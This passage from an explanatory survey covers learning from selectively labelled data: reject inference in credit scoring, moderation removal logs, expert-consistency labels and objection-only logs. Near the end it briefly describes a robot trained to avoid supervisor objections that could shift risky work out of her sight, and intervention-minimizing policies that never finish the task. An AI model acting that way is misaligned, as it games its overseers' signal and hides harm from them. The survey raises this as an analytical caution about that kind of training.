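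| Parcelling, rates doubled | 0.8 | 19.2 | 20 |

The 10 extra defaults come entirely from the analyst's factor of two. If the recorded features contain everything relevant, extrapolation is right. If the loan officers turned away people who mentioned gambling debts, as in the earlier example, about 20 of the 32 would have defaulted and parcelling is nearly right. The lender's files look the same in both cases, but the choice of method changes its decisions. A lender that breaks even at a default rate of 40 per cent would start lending to applicants without steady jobs after extrapolating and keep refusing them after parcelling. Estimates vary even more with a hard cut-off. None of the 40 counts as a default if the cut-off is 50 per cent, and 32 do if it is 20 per cent.

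### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's selection model is meant to estimate from the data how accepted and refused applicants differ in hidden ways. It has one equation for acceptance and another for default. Each includes an error term for everything the recorded features miss, and the two errors may be correlated.

Suppose officers accepted a few applicants whose files looked hopeless, presumably because they knew something in the applicants' favour. If these borrowers default less often than their files predict, that suggests unrecorded facts influenced the officers and also affect repayment. The model then raises the predicted risk of refused applicants, since the unrecorded facts about them were probably unfavourable. Heckman's original model was for continuous outcomes. In 1985, Meng and Schmidt adapted it to outcomes with two values, such as default and repayment,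 in a version called a "bivariate probit".

The bivariate probit assumes normally distributed errors and works best with a variable that affects acceptance but not default, such as how lenient the loan officer is. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, go through the possible cases and find only one in which the method should help. The lender must have departed from its scoring rule, because otherwise there are no surprising acceptances to learn from. The departures must also have been based on facts that are missing from the new model and that affect default.

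Other researchers look for the reverse, a "shadow variable" that predicts repayment but plays no direct part in acceptance. A 2013 analysis of the German bank's data used the number of months a borrower had lived at their current address. Bücker re-examined that analysis and found that this variable had almost no effect on acceptance but also barely predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a customary minimum of 10. Of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, and the bank relied heavily on that score in deciding whom to accept. None of the six characteristics in the Lending Club data qualified as a shadow variable either. Bücker argues that this is to be expected, because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them.

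### Self-training and credit-bureau data

Self-training repeats extrapolation in small steps. The lender trains a model on its borrowers, labels only the refused applicants whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently, adds them to the training data, and trains again. An early mistake can spread because each new model learns from the previous model's predictions. A model may also be confidently wrong about applicants unlike any borrower in its training data.

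Kozodoi and colleagues designed a version to limit these errors. It first sets aside the refused applicants who least resemble borrowers, and those who resemble them most, because these close matches add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels a few applicants with extreme scores, marking more as defaults than as repayments. A more powerful model learns from the enlarged data, and the process repeats until that model's estimated performance stops improving. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also use an outlier detector to restrict which applicants receive labels.

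A lender can also buy actual repayment records from credit bureaus for some of the people it refused, because they borrowed elsewhere. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013) explains how the credit bureau Experian searched for refused applicants who opened an account with another lender at around the same time, and counted them as good if they stayed below a set level of arrears for the next 12 months.

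These outcomes are also selective, because they exist only for people another lender accepted. The other lender's loan may also be easier or harder to repay than the one they were refused. Still, Crook and Banasik report that when Ash and Meester tried the approach on business leases in 2002, it brought the estimated share of bad leases considerably closer to the true share at every approval rate. Chen and Astebro raise concerns about the legality, quality and cost of such data.

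### Hand and Henley's argument

The statisticians David Hand and William Henley challenged reject inference itself in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). They pointed out that the lender's record lacks P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), the default rate among refused applicants of a given type. The files of refused applicants show how common each type is among the refused, but an analyst can't use them to work out its default rate without adding an assumption.

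In fuzzy augmentation, for example, a refused applicant with a predicted default risk of 30 per cent enters the data as 0.3 of a default and 0.7 of a repayment. Logistic regression sets its weights so that the prediction errors balance out for every feature. The added applicant matches the prediction exactly, so the errors still balance. As adimajo notes, refitting with these applicants therefore produces the same model, however many the lender adds. Crook and Banasik warn that extrapolation also makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because the lender treats its own guesses as extra observations.

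Hand and Henley also criticised reweighting because it gives biased results if the old model used a feature that affects default and the new model leaves it out. For instance, a lender might have refused people with court judgments for debt. If the new model doesn't include such judgments, the borrowers in a band are safer than the refused applicants they are supposed to represent.

Extrapolating from approved applicants to refused ones may be accurate enough in some cases, but it can't be relied on in general. Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, agrees that a model built on approved applicants provides no new information about refused ones, but finds that it extrapolates "quite well". Gayler, in *A case study of reject inference*, describes a dataset in which outcomes from other lenders showed that extrapolation from accepted applicants had been very misleading.

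A better reply to Hand and Henley is that reweighting could help when the model is too simple. If risk rises along a curve and the lender fits a straight line, the best line depends on which applicants it most needs to fit. The files of refused applicants show where they lie on the curve, so reweighting could produce a more useful line even though it adds no outcomes. Banasik and Crook describe reweighting as a tacit admission that the model is inadequate in this way. The benefit still depends on whether the borrowers in each band are a fair guide to the refused applicants in it. Parcelling, Heckman's model and bureau data don't refute Hand and Henley, because each relies on an assumption or information from outside the files.

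### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

Crook and Banasik tested several methods on data from a lender that occasionally accepted almost all applicants to learn about them. The sample covered 12,208 people who applied in 1997. The lender sent 35 per cent of their accounts for debt recovery within a year, and the researchers counted these accounts as bad. The lender also recorded which applicants it would normally have refused, about a third of them.

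The researchers measured ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. A model trained on applicants the lender would normally accept scored 0.7818 on a sample of all applicants. A model trained on everyone scored 0.7837, so even perfect knowledge of the refused applicants' outcomes would hardly have improved the ranking. Reweighting lowered the score to 0.7765.

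Crook and Banasik imitated stricter lenders by building an acceptance model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and using it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. They then trained default models on only the top 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent and tested them on 3,222 applicants of all kinds. The table gives the percentage of applicants that each model classified correctly. A model trained on applicants from the whole ranking reached 73.65 per cent.

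| Share accepted | Borrowers only | Reweighting | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.20 | 69.77 | 69.80 |
| 40% | 70.58 | 68.56 | 70.20 |
| 60% | 71.97 | 72.38 | 71.79 |
| 80% | 72.47 | 72.84 | 72.63 |

The strictest lender's model had the most room for improvement, about 3.5 percentage points, but both methods made it slightly worse. The methods helped at higher acceptance rates, where there was less to correct. When the features were coded differently, reweighting at 80 per cent acceptance gave the largest improvement, 1.1 points.

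Most of the strictest lender's loss of accuracy came from a badly placed threshold. Only 11 per cent of its borrowers were bad, compared with a third of all applicants, so its model classified too many people as good. When the researchers set the threshold using the true share of bad applicants, the borrowers-only model's accuracy rose from 70.20 to 72.56 per cent without any change to its ranking of applicants. A lender might therefore gain more from estimating that share well than from inferring hundreds of labels.

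Banasik and Crook later tried the bivariate probit on the same data. For the strictest lender, the AUC rose from 0.7842 to 0.7844, and the share of correct classifications fell from 70.11 to 69.77 per cent. The estimated correlation between the two errors was close to zero, so the model made almost no correction. Combining the bivariate probit with reweighting reduced correct classifications to 56.80 per cent, worse than the 66.6 per cent the lender would have achieved by classifying every applicant as good.

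They also worked out that reweighting failed because the few accepted borrowers who looked as if they should have been refused were much safer than the applicants who actually were. At 20 per cent acceptance, just 37 such borrowers had to stand in for 4,604 of the refused applicants in the training data. Six of the 37 (16 per cent) were bad, compared with 39 per cent of all refused applicants in the training data.

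### Random loans at Monedo

Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and another 1,967 that Monedo had approved at random to see how all kinds of applicants would repay. Borrowers counted as bad if they fell at least three months behind, as did 39 per cent of those accepted normally and 66 per cent of those approved at random. Since Monedo normally accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, these rates imply that roughly 73 to 84 per cent of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind.

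The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the random loans. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the applicants with the best scores, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

| Method | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label every refused applicant bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
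| Labels from credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' self-training | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods made little difference, and several increased the share of bad loans. Labelling every refused applicant as bad gave the worst results, even though most of them probably would have been bad borrowers. The new self-training method avoided about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. That is the best result for reject inference in either dataset, but it comes from one lender and from the method's designers, three of whom worked at Monedo at the time.

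In simulations of a population where 30 per cent of applicants were good, the new method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost by ignoring refused applicants. It helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20 per cent of applicants, and it helped less when good and bad applicants looked more alike. Heckman's model did better once staff used a hidden feature to override more than a fifth of the scoring model's decisions, a case Banasik and Crook had identified in theory. Labelling all the refused applicants produced weaker models than labelling a small, carefully chosen group.

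Refused applicants were more useful for checking a model than for training one. If the strictest lender in Crook and Banasik's experiment had tested its model only on its own borrowers, it would have believed the model was right 89 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 70 per cent. To reduce this error, Kozodoi and colleagues gave each refused applicant in the test data a random outcome, based on the default probability from an existing scoring model, and averaged the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a lender using this check to set its acceptance rate would earn about $29 more on an average loan of $375, compared with about $3 more from the better training method. These estimates assume the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes.

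Reject inference may cause further problems when lenders use it repeatedly. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several reject-inference methods on three datasets, in a cycle where the lender keeps retraining its model on the results of its own decisions. Accuracy rose, so a lender tracking only accuracy would have thought its model was improving, but the models became much worse at screening out defaulters.

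### Effects on fairness

Reject inference can make past discrimination look like evidence of risk. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants gets 500 from each of two districts. It accepts 400 from the north and 200 from the south, and 10 per cent of the borrowers in each district default. An analyst then uses parcelling and assumes that refused applicants are twice as likely to default as accepted ones.

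| District | Accepted | Observed defaults | Refused | Assumed defaults | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 12% |
| South | 200 | 20 | 300 | 60 | 16% |

Southern applicants now look a third riskier only because the lender refused them more often. Those who did get loans repaid just as reliably as other borrowers. A model trained on these labels could learn to penalise a southern address, and the lender would then refuse more people from the south. The higher estimate might still be correct if loan officers had good reasons for those refusals that they didn't record.

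Reweighting could have the opposite effect. Each southern borrower would count for 2.5 applicants and each northern one for 1.25, so the good repayment records of the few southerners the lender accepted would have more influence on the new model. Women's World Banking's *Beyond Biases*, which is about low-income women's access to business credit, likewise argues that reject inference could reduce the bias that builds up when a lender keeps learning from its own approvals.

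There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. *Ensuring fairness in credit scoring* (2025), an abstract from the University of Edinburgh's Credit Research Centre, lists the risk of amplifying past discrimination among the open questions for lenders. Another abstract from the centre, *Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?*, describes a comparison of extrapolation, hard cut-offs, fuzzy augmentation and parcelling on Lending Club data, but gives no results. It describes the fairness it measures as "inferred". A fairness score that relies on inferred outcomes could favour whichever method shares its assumptions. The researchers plan to repeat the work on data from a lender that include a real sensitive attribute and refusals that depended on unobserved factors.

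## Decisions as labels: learning from content moderators' removals

A developer can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by predicting the decision instead. In the earlier notation, such a model estimates P(D = 0 | X), the chance that past decision makers would have refused a case with these features, rather than P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that the case would turn out badly. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that developers can generally test such a model with standard techniques. As with the 1,000 loan applicants, though, even a perfect score would show only that the model imitates past decisions well.

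Content platforms mostly have to train models to imitate moderators' removal decisions, because nobody measures the harm each post does. Removals are a good stand-in for harm only if moderators removed posts because they were harmful.

### What a removal label contains

A moderator may remove a comment because it breaks a rule, because she reads the rule more strictly than her colleagues do, or because she is clearing a whole thread after an argument got out of hand. The database entry is "removed" in each case, and it stays the same if the platform later changes the rule.

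Moderators often clear whole threads. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit moderation logs, found that almost 40 per cent of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put the entire thread under review. If a classifier is given only the text of such a comment, there may be nothing objectionable in it to detect. One removed comment said that something had been "a good experiment" after the smoke cleared.

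Evidence from another network, Bluesky, gives a rough idea of how often a second reader would disagree with a moderation label. Software assigns six of the nine main labels that Bluesky's moderation service attaches to posts, such as those for nudity and self-harm, and people assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,000 labelled posts, spread evenly across the nine categories. Two of the researchers judged each post separately under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. They considered 83.7 per cent of the posts unsafe, so about one in six examples would be wrong for a classifier trained on this sample. The error rate across all of Bluesky's labels could be higher or lower, because the sample gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. A decision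 record also contains the opposite mistake, because posts that broke the rules but that nobody removed look the same as harmless ones.

### Inherited and reversed bias

Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that training on biased decisions passes the bias on to the model for some choices of label and has the opposite effect for others.

Suppose 100 loan applicants from one ethnic group have identical files. A loan officer interviews them without recording the interviews, and learns that 30 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 40 have a 70 per cent chance and 30 have a 40 per cent chance. A fair officer would accept anyone whose chance is at least 60 per cent, but a biased officer would require 80 per cent from this group.

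| | Fair officer | Biased officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 70 | 30 |
| Borrowers who repay | 55 | 27 |
| Predicted repayment, trained on borrowers only | 79% | 90% |
| Predicted acceptance, trained on decisions | 70% | 30% |
| Predicted repayment, counting every refused applicant as a defaulter | 55% | 27% |

A model that imitates the biased officer learns that people in this group seldom get loans, and it refuses more of them. A model trained on data that codes missing outcomes as defaults also refuses more of them. But a model trained only on borrowers' repayments becomes more favourable to the group as the officer becomes more biased, because the few applicants who met the higher bar were unusually reliable. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It doesn't make the model more accurate, because the biased officer's data lead it to overestimate the true repayment rate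 for all 100 applicants, 67 per cent, by more than the fair officer's data do.

The reversal depends on the officer knowing things that aren't in the file. Otherwise, borrowers with the same file would repay at the same rate under either officer, and the officer's bias wouldn't change the prediction. The proof also assumes that the outcome is recorded without bias, which would be false if, for example, police officers planted evidence on people they searched. It covers decision makers who set a different threshold for one group, and Rambachan and Roth caution that discrimination based on stereotypes could have other effects. They also show that the effect can go in either direction if the model isn't allowed to use race and the other features don't reveal it.

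They illustrated the results with New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped pedestrians and searched some of them for contraband. They used data from 2008 to 2013, including more than 350,000 searches, and created artificial records by "undoing" half of the searches. They varied the share of the remaining searches that involved African Americans from 80 to 95 per cent to represent different degrees of police bias. The officer's stated reason for each stop served as the unobservable, which the simulated police could use but the models could not. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what the searches found put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models trained on the decision to search, or on records that counted everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, put more of them there. The simulation included only people whom real officers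 had searched, so it provides little evidence about pedestrians they did not search.

A classifier trained on removals learns to predict moderators' decisions, so it inherits their biases. If moderators remove posts written in African American Vernacular English more readily than equivalent posts in standard English, the classifier will learn to do the same. If it is then tested against the moderators' own decisions, its biased removals will be scored as correct.

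### Disagreement among Reddit's moderators

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit, with help from bots such as AutoModerator, which can remove any comment that contains a listed word. Alipour and colleagues used five years of moderation logs from 24 communities, ending with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The logs record 4,272,178 approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. People took 55.9 per cent of those actions. The researchers identified bots by terms such as "auto" and "bot" in their usernames, so they may have misclassified some accounts.

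They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 actions, or 13.54 per cent of the total. Each disputed case has at least two actions, so these cases involve at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 8 per cent. The paper's description of one case in seven is therefore too high as a share of comments.

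In these cases, 95.49 per cent of bots' first actions were removals, compared with 31.33 per cent of humans' first actions. Alipour and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, and that in 93.46 per cent of those, a human approval came directly after the bot's removal. They also report that only 46 per cent of disputed cases involved a bot. The 87 and 46 per cent figures can't be shares of the same cases, so the bots' exact role in the disputes is unclear.

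The researchers conclude that bots remove too much. Their examples of crude keyword filters include one that removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a ban on transgender topics matched the letters "tren". But like the reversal rate for appeals in the EU, these percentages don't give an error rate, because reversals are known only for removals that someone reviewed. In some political communities, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when commenters were talking about themselves, and moderators rarely reversed these removals.

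Human moderators also overruled one another. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting decisions, the moderator who acted later had on average been in the role 51 days longer than the one who acted first. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. The pattern would also fit a team in which senior moderators simply have the last word.

The communities had all opted in to publishing their logs, and the researchers chose those with the most data. Most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Disputes may be rarer in a community about gardening, or in one whose moderators keep their logs private.

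### Language models and disputed comments

Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the final decisions. They took 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. Six models received the community's name, description and rules along with the comment, and had to approve or remove it. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights performance on approvals and removals equally. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 70B, the best model overall.

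| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only people involved | 0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, only people involved | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot involved | 0.51 |

The model did no better than chance when people disagreed with each other, as one would expect if those cases were hard. More surprisingly, it did just as badly on undisputed cases that involved bots. This may be because many of these decisions depended on something other than the text, such as the age of the user's account or the closure of a thread, and nobody had looked at them again.

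A second measure gave the same pattern. The researchers trained a smaller model on the comments and calculated how much the text helped it predict the recorded decision:

log₂ P(decision | text) − log₂ P(decision)

If half of all comments are removed, and the text of one removed comment raises the model's estimate of the chance of removal to 80 per cent, the score is about 0.7. If the text lowers the estimate to 10 per cent, the score is about −2.3, because the text pointed towards the wrong answer. Scores were generally lower for disputes among people and for undisputed bot cases than for undisputed human decisions. They were higher for disputes that involved bots, perhaps because a person reading an innocent comment can easily see that a keyword filter made a mistake.

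Llama 70B also agreed with human moderators slightly more often when they removed a disputed comment than when they approved one. The researchers' statistical model estimates agreement of about 53 per cent on removals and 49 per cent on approvals, other things being equal. The gap is statistically clear, but the clarity of the text had a larger effect on agreement.

Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the Bluesky study, which used more recent models, Majumdar and colleagues found that the best one had an F1 score of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. It did about equally well whether it was given written policy or past decisions. But they scored the models against their own careful judgments of each post. Even a better model can't work out the reason for a removal if that reason isn't in the text it receives.

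### One comment with two labels

One Reddit user called himself a "europoor" and wrote that he would keep his body fat up until spring. AutoModerator removed the comment because its racism filter included that word, and a moderator reversed the removal. Anyone who trains a classifier on this case has to choose which decision to use as the label. Using the removal would train the classifier to treat similar comments as racist and remove them, while using the reversal would make the comment an example of acceptable speech.

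The last action seems the better choice, and Alipour and colleagues treat it as the correct one. But it helps only with comments that somebody reviewed. For example, the filter might remove 100 comments containing the word, and moderators might review 20 of them and restore 16.

| Label used for training | Removed | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action, all comments | 100 | 0 | 100% |
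| Last action, all comments | 84 | 16 | 84% |
| Last action, reviewed comments only | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Moderators found that most of the removals they reviewed were wrong. But a classifier trained on the last action for all 100 comments would still learn to remove comments containing the word, because 80 of the labels come from the filter alone. Training only on the 20 reviewed comments avoids this but brings back the selective labels problem. Moderators may have reviewed those 20 because they looked harmless or because their authors complained, in which case the other 80 might deserve removal more often.

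The last action also doesn't always settle what the right answer was. In another of the study's examples, AutoModerator removed a comment, a moderator restored it, and a second moderator removed it again. If the second moderator hadn't acted, the label would have been "approved".

### Choosing the annotators

Developers can also pay several people to label each comment for training, but they then have to decide whose opinions to use. In an early study of this choice, *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten online workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, and tested each set against all three kinds of rating.

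Women rated the comments as slightly less toxic on average than men did, and they agreed with one another less. The table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught, depending on whose ratings defined "toxic".

| Ratings used for training | Tested on women's ratings | Tested on men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Women's | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Changing the training ratings made a difference of only 0.01, while changing the test ratings made a difference of 0.04. Classifiers trained on men's ratings did tend to give more weight to the most offensive terms, but the choice of annotators had a larger effect on how good the classifiers appeared to be than on the classifiers themselves. Binns and colleagues used gender mainly because the data made it easy to study, and did not set out to draw general conclusions about men and women.

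Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement within each group. If a platform labels a comment toxic whenever at least half of its raters do, a comment that splits ten raters evenly gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) preserves the difference by keeping the fraction of raters who called each of 1.8 million comments toxic, alongside the majority verdict. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses individual ratings to identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, as candidates for human review. Neither approach works on an ordinary removal log, where most posts have only one decision.

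### Trusting experts where they agree

Outcomes, like decisions, can be poor labels. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which ones a social worker should investigate. The county introduced a model to help them by predicting whether a child will be placed outside the home. Some children at risk never need to leave home, because their families get other help, and a model trained on placements learns to treat them as safe. Also, if workers never investigate a certain type of call, the record has no outcomes for it.

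De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree, and outcomes everywhere else. If A is the set of cases on which experts agree, the label for case i is

label = Dᵢ if case i is in A, and Yᵢ otherwise

Here D = 1 means workers investigate, and Y = 1 means the child is placed outside the home. Suppose nearly every worker would investigate a call about a family with a history of drug abuse, and the visit leads to treatment for the parents but no placement. The outcome label would be 0, but the new label is 1. If nearly every worker would dismiss a call, the outcome is missing, and the new label is 0.

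A is hard to find when only one worker handled each call. The researchers first train a model to predict workers' decisions, then select the calls where the worker made the decision that the model predicts with at least 95 per cent confidence. This step alone could select calls that reflect one person's habits rather than a consensus. If a single worker takes most of the calls on Sunday nights and dismisses a certain kind, the model will predict dismissal with high confidence. So the researchers calculate how each prediction would change if a given worker's cases counted slightly more in training. They keep a call in A if the influence on its prediction is spread over several workers and is mostly in the same direction, or if no worker has any noticeable influence.

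The method partly avoids the problem of unobservables. If workers often changed their minds because of something a caller said that isn't in the data, the model could not predict their decisions with 95 per cent confidence, so those calls would stay out of A.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model. They withheld two outcomes from the models during training, namely whether the social worker found the allegations substantiated and whether the county offered the family services. The model trained on placements predicted placements well but did not give high scores to families with either of the other two outcomes. The model trained on workers' decisions did much better on those families and much worse on placements. The model trained on the combined labels kept nearly all of the accuracy on placements, and considerably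 more of its highest-scored calls involved substantiated allegations or offers of services.

This is good evidence that the workers recognised risks that don't appear in placement data. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the researchers could check results only for calls that workers had investigated. If workers consistently dismissed a type of call that did involve danger, neither the training data nor the test would reveal it. In an earlier test on Allegheny data, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* used dismissals that a model could predict with near certainty as labels and found no difference in overall performance, probably because there were few such dismissals.

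### When experts share a bias

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records of decisions can't confirm this assumption, and they simulated what happens when it is false. They took vital signs from real emergency-room patients and invented 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but some patients needed priority for other reasons, such as severe pain. The table gives each model's AUC for identifying patients who truly needed priority.

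| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All wrongly turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The combined labels were robust to considerable bias. When only some experts turned away all women, or when all experts turned away women most of the time, the decisions were not predictable enough to enter A, and the model relied on outcomes instead. When every expert turned away every woman, the method treated their agreement as knowledge, and the model became far worse than one trained on outcomes alone. This loss, 0.193, was about three times the gain in the best case.

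The researchers suggest comparing the shares of women and men a model selects before and after adding the experts' decisions, and treating a shift as a warning sign. In the disastrous case, the gap between the sexes shifted by 59 percentage points. But it also shifted by 10 to 21 points in simulations where the method did no harm, and a shift can be a correction if the outcome data were biased. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the change makes sense.

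Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to the prediction. The 2018 paper suggests using the method for defendants ineligible for bail, such as some people charged with murder in New Hampshire, because every judge would detain them. But if the law requires detention, the judges' agreement is not evidence that these defendants would miss their court dates. A model trained to predict missed court dates would learn the legal requirement as if it were a fact about the defendants.

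Content moderation has similar cases. On Reddit, the method would count AutoModerator as one decision maker, so A would probably exclude a prediction based mostly on its keyword filter. But if the human moderators had also been told to remove every comment containing a listed word, their decisions would easily pass the test, whether or not the comments did any harm.

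## Silence as evidence: learning when only objections are recorded

On a large platform, a comment is usually labeled "kept" because nobody objected to it, and rarely because a moderator read and approved it. A removal log is therefore often a log of objections, and anyone who trains a model on it has to decide what to infer when nobody objected.

When a log records only objections, the absence of one does not necessarily mean approval. The supervisor of a warehouse robot might let a movement pass because she thinks it is fine, because she is looking at her phone, or because she doesn't dislike it enough to stop the machine and restart it. She might also press the stop button three seconds late, when the robot is already doing something else. In each case, the log shows no objection to the original movement.

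Some methods assume approval when no one objects. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that trains a robot on its own past work and on people's corrections. Sirius gives little weight to what the robot did just before a person took over, and treats the rest of the robot's uninterrupted work as usually reasonable.

### The objection formula

A short formula separates what the supervisor thinks of a case from whether she reacts to it:

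P(objection | x) = e(x) × P(objectionable | x)

Here x stands for a case's recorded features, and e(x) is the propensity introduced earlier, the chance that someone notices and objects when a case is objectionable. The formula assumes that nobody objects to acceptable cases.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 movements in an aisle beside the supervisor's desk and 1,000 in an aisle at the far end of the warehouse.

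| Aisle | Objectionable movements | Objections if she catches 50% everywhere | Objections if she catches 90% near her desk and 10% far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the desk | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Far end | 400 | 200 | 40 |

When e is constant, the log undercounts objectionable movements in both aisles by the same factor. It still ranks the aisles correctly, and an engineer who knows that e is 0.5 can double the counts. She could estimate e by reviewing video of a random sample of movements, or by looking at a type of movement that is always objectionable, such as driving into a shelf. If the supervisor stops half of those, e is 0.5.

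When e varies, as in the last column, the ranking reverses. A model trained on this log would predict objections well, but it would rate the desk aisle as more than twice as dangerous as the far one because it has learned where the supervisor looks. A robot trained to avoid objections could improve its score by doing its risky work at the far end.

The log doesn't show which situation the engineer is in. Forty objections in 1,000 movements could mean that 40 movements were objectionable and the supervisor caught them all, that 400 were and she caught a tenth, or that all 1,000 were and she caught one in 25. As with selective labels, a longer log would not show which is true. Somebody has to check a sample of the movements that drew no objection.

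### Reddit's unremoved comments

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of Reddit's most popular communities. They looked for comments that broke any of eight norms most large communities share, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and pornographic links, and estimated how many of these comments moderators had removed.

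The researchers trained one classifier on each community's removals and flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers predicted removal. They did this because most comments are harmless, so finding violations by reading random ones would have been slow. Three trained raters judged each comment in a sample of the flagged ones and confirmed roughly one in five as violations. The researchers also checked unflagged comments by hand and found that about 1 per cent were violations.

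For example, in one round of their calculation for the community r/videos, the classifiers flagged 1,249 of 5,000 comments. A fifth of those, plus 1 per cent of the rest, comes to about 290 violations, or just under 6 per cent of the comments.

Across all the communities, moderators removed 4.86 per cent of violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54 per cent in December 2020, so the average e was about one in twenty in the earlier period and one in ten in the later one. If every unremoved comment in the earlier log were labelled "kept", a classifier's training data would contain almost 20 violations with that label for each one labelled "removed".

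The change in e also distorts trends. Park and colleagues estimate that violations fell from about 6 per cent of comments to just over 4 per cent, though the fall is uncertain because the ranges around the two estimates overlap. But the violations that moderators removed rose from roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of all comments, so someone who counted only removals would conclude that behaviour had got worse.

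Dividing by e would not fully repair the log for any period, because e varied with the kind of comment. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A model trained on the removals would underestimate how often those political claims and slurs break the norms, relative to other kinds of comment.

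Some of the silence was approval, however. Park and colleagues note that certain communities choose to allow content that breaks one of the shared norms, such as vulgar comments. Moderators there may have read such a comment and chosen to leave it up. Reddit's moderators also often disagree with one another, as the last section showed. The study measures how often moderators enforced the shared norms, which is not quite the same as how often they missed comments they would have wanted to remove.

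### Robots that learn to avoid being stopped

Roboticists use objection logs because pressing a stop button takes much less work than demonstrating a whole task. Many of their methods use reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect more reward. One method, RLIF, gives the robot a penalty when the supervisor intervenes and zero at all other times, so the robot does best when the supervisor never intervenes.

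Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how much this leaves open. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends in situation s taking action a, with later moments counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes at that point, the policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

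where the sum covers every pair of situation and action. All the values of d that some policy could achieve form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. A weighted sum like I(d) is lowest on a face of that solid, which may be a single corner or a large flat side. All the policies on that face have the same intervention rate, so the log gives no reason to prefer one to another.

The size of the face depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If she stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. If she stops only one bad action in one situation, many policies remain, including many that never finish the task. The researchers measure how informative her interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face.

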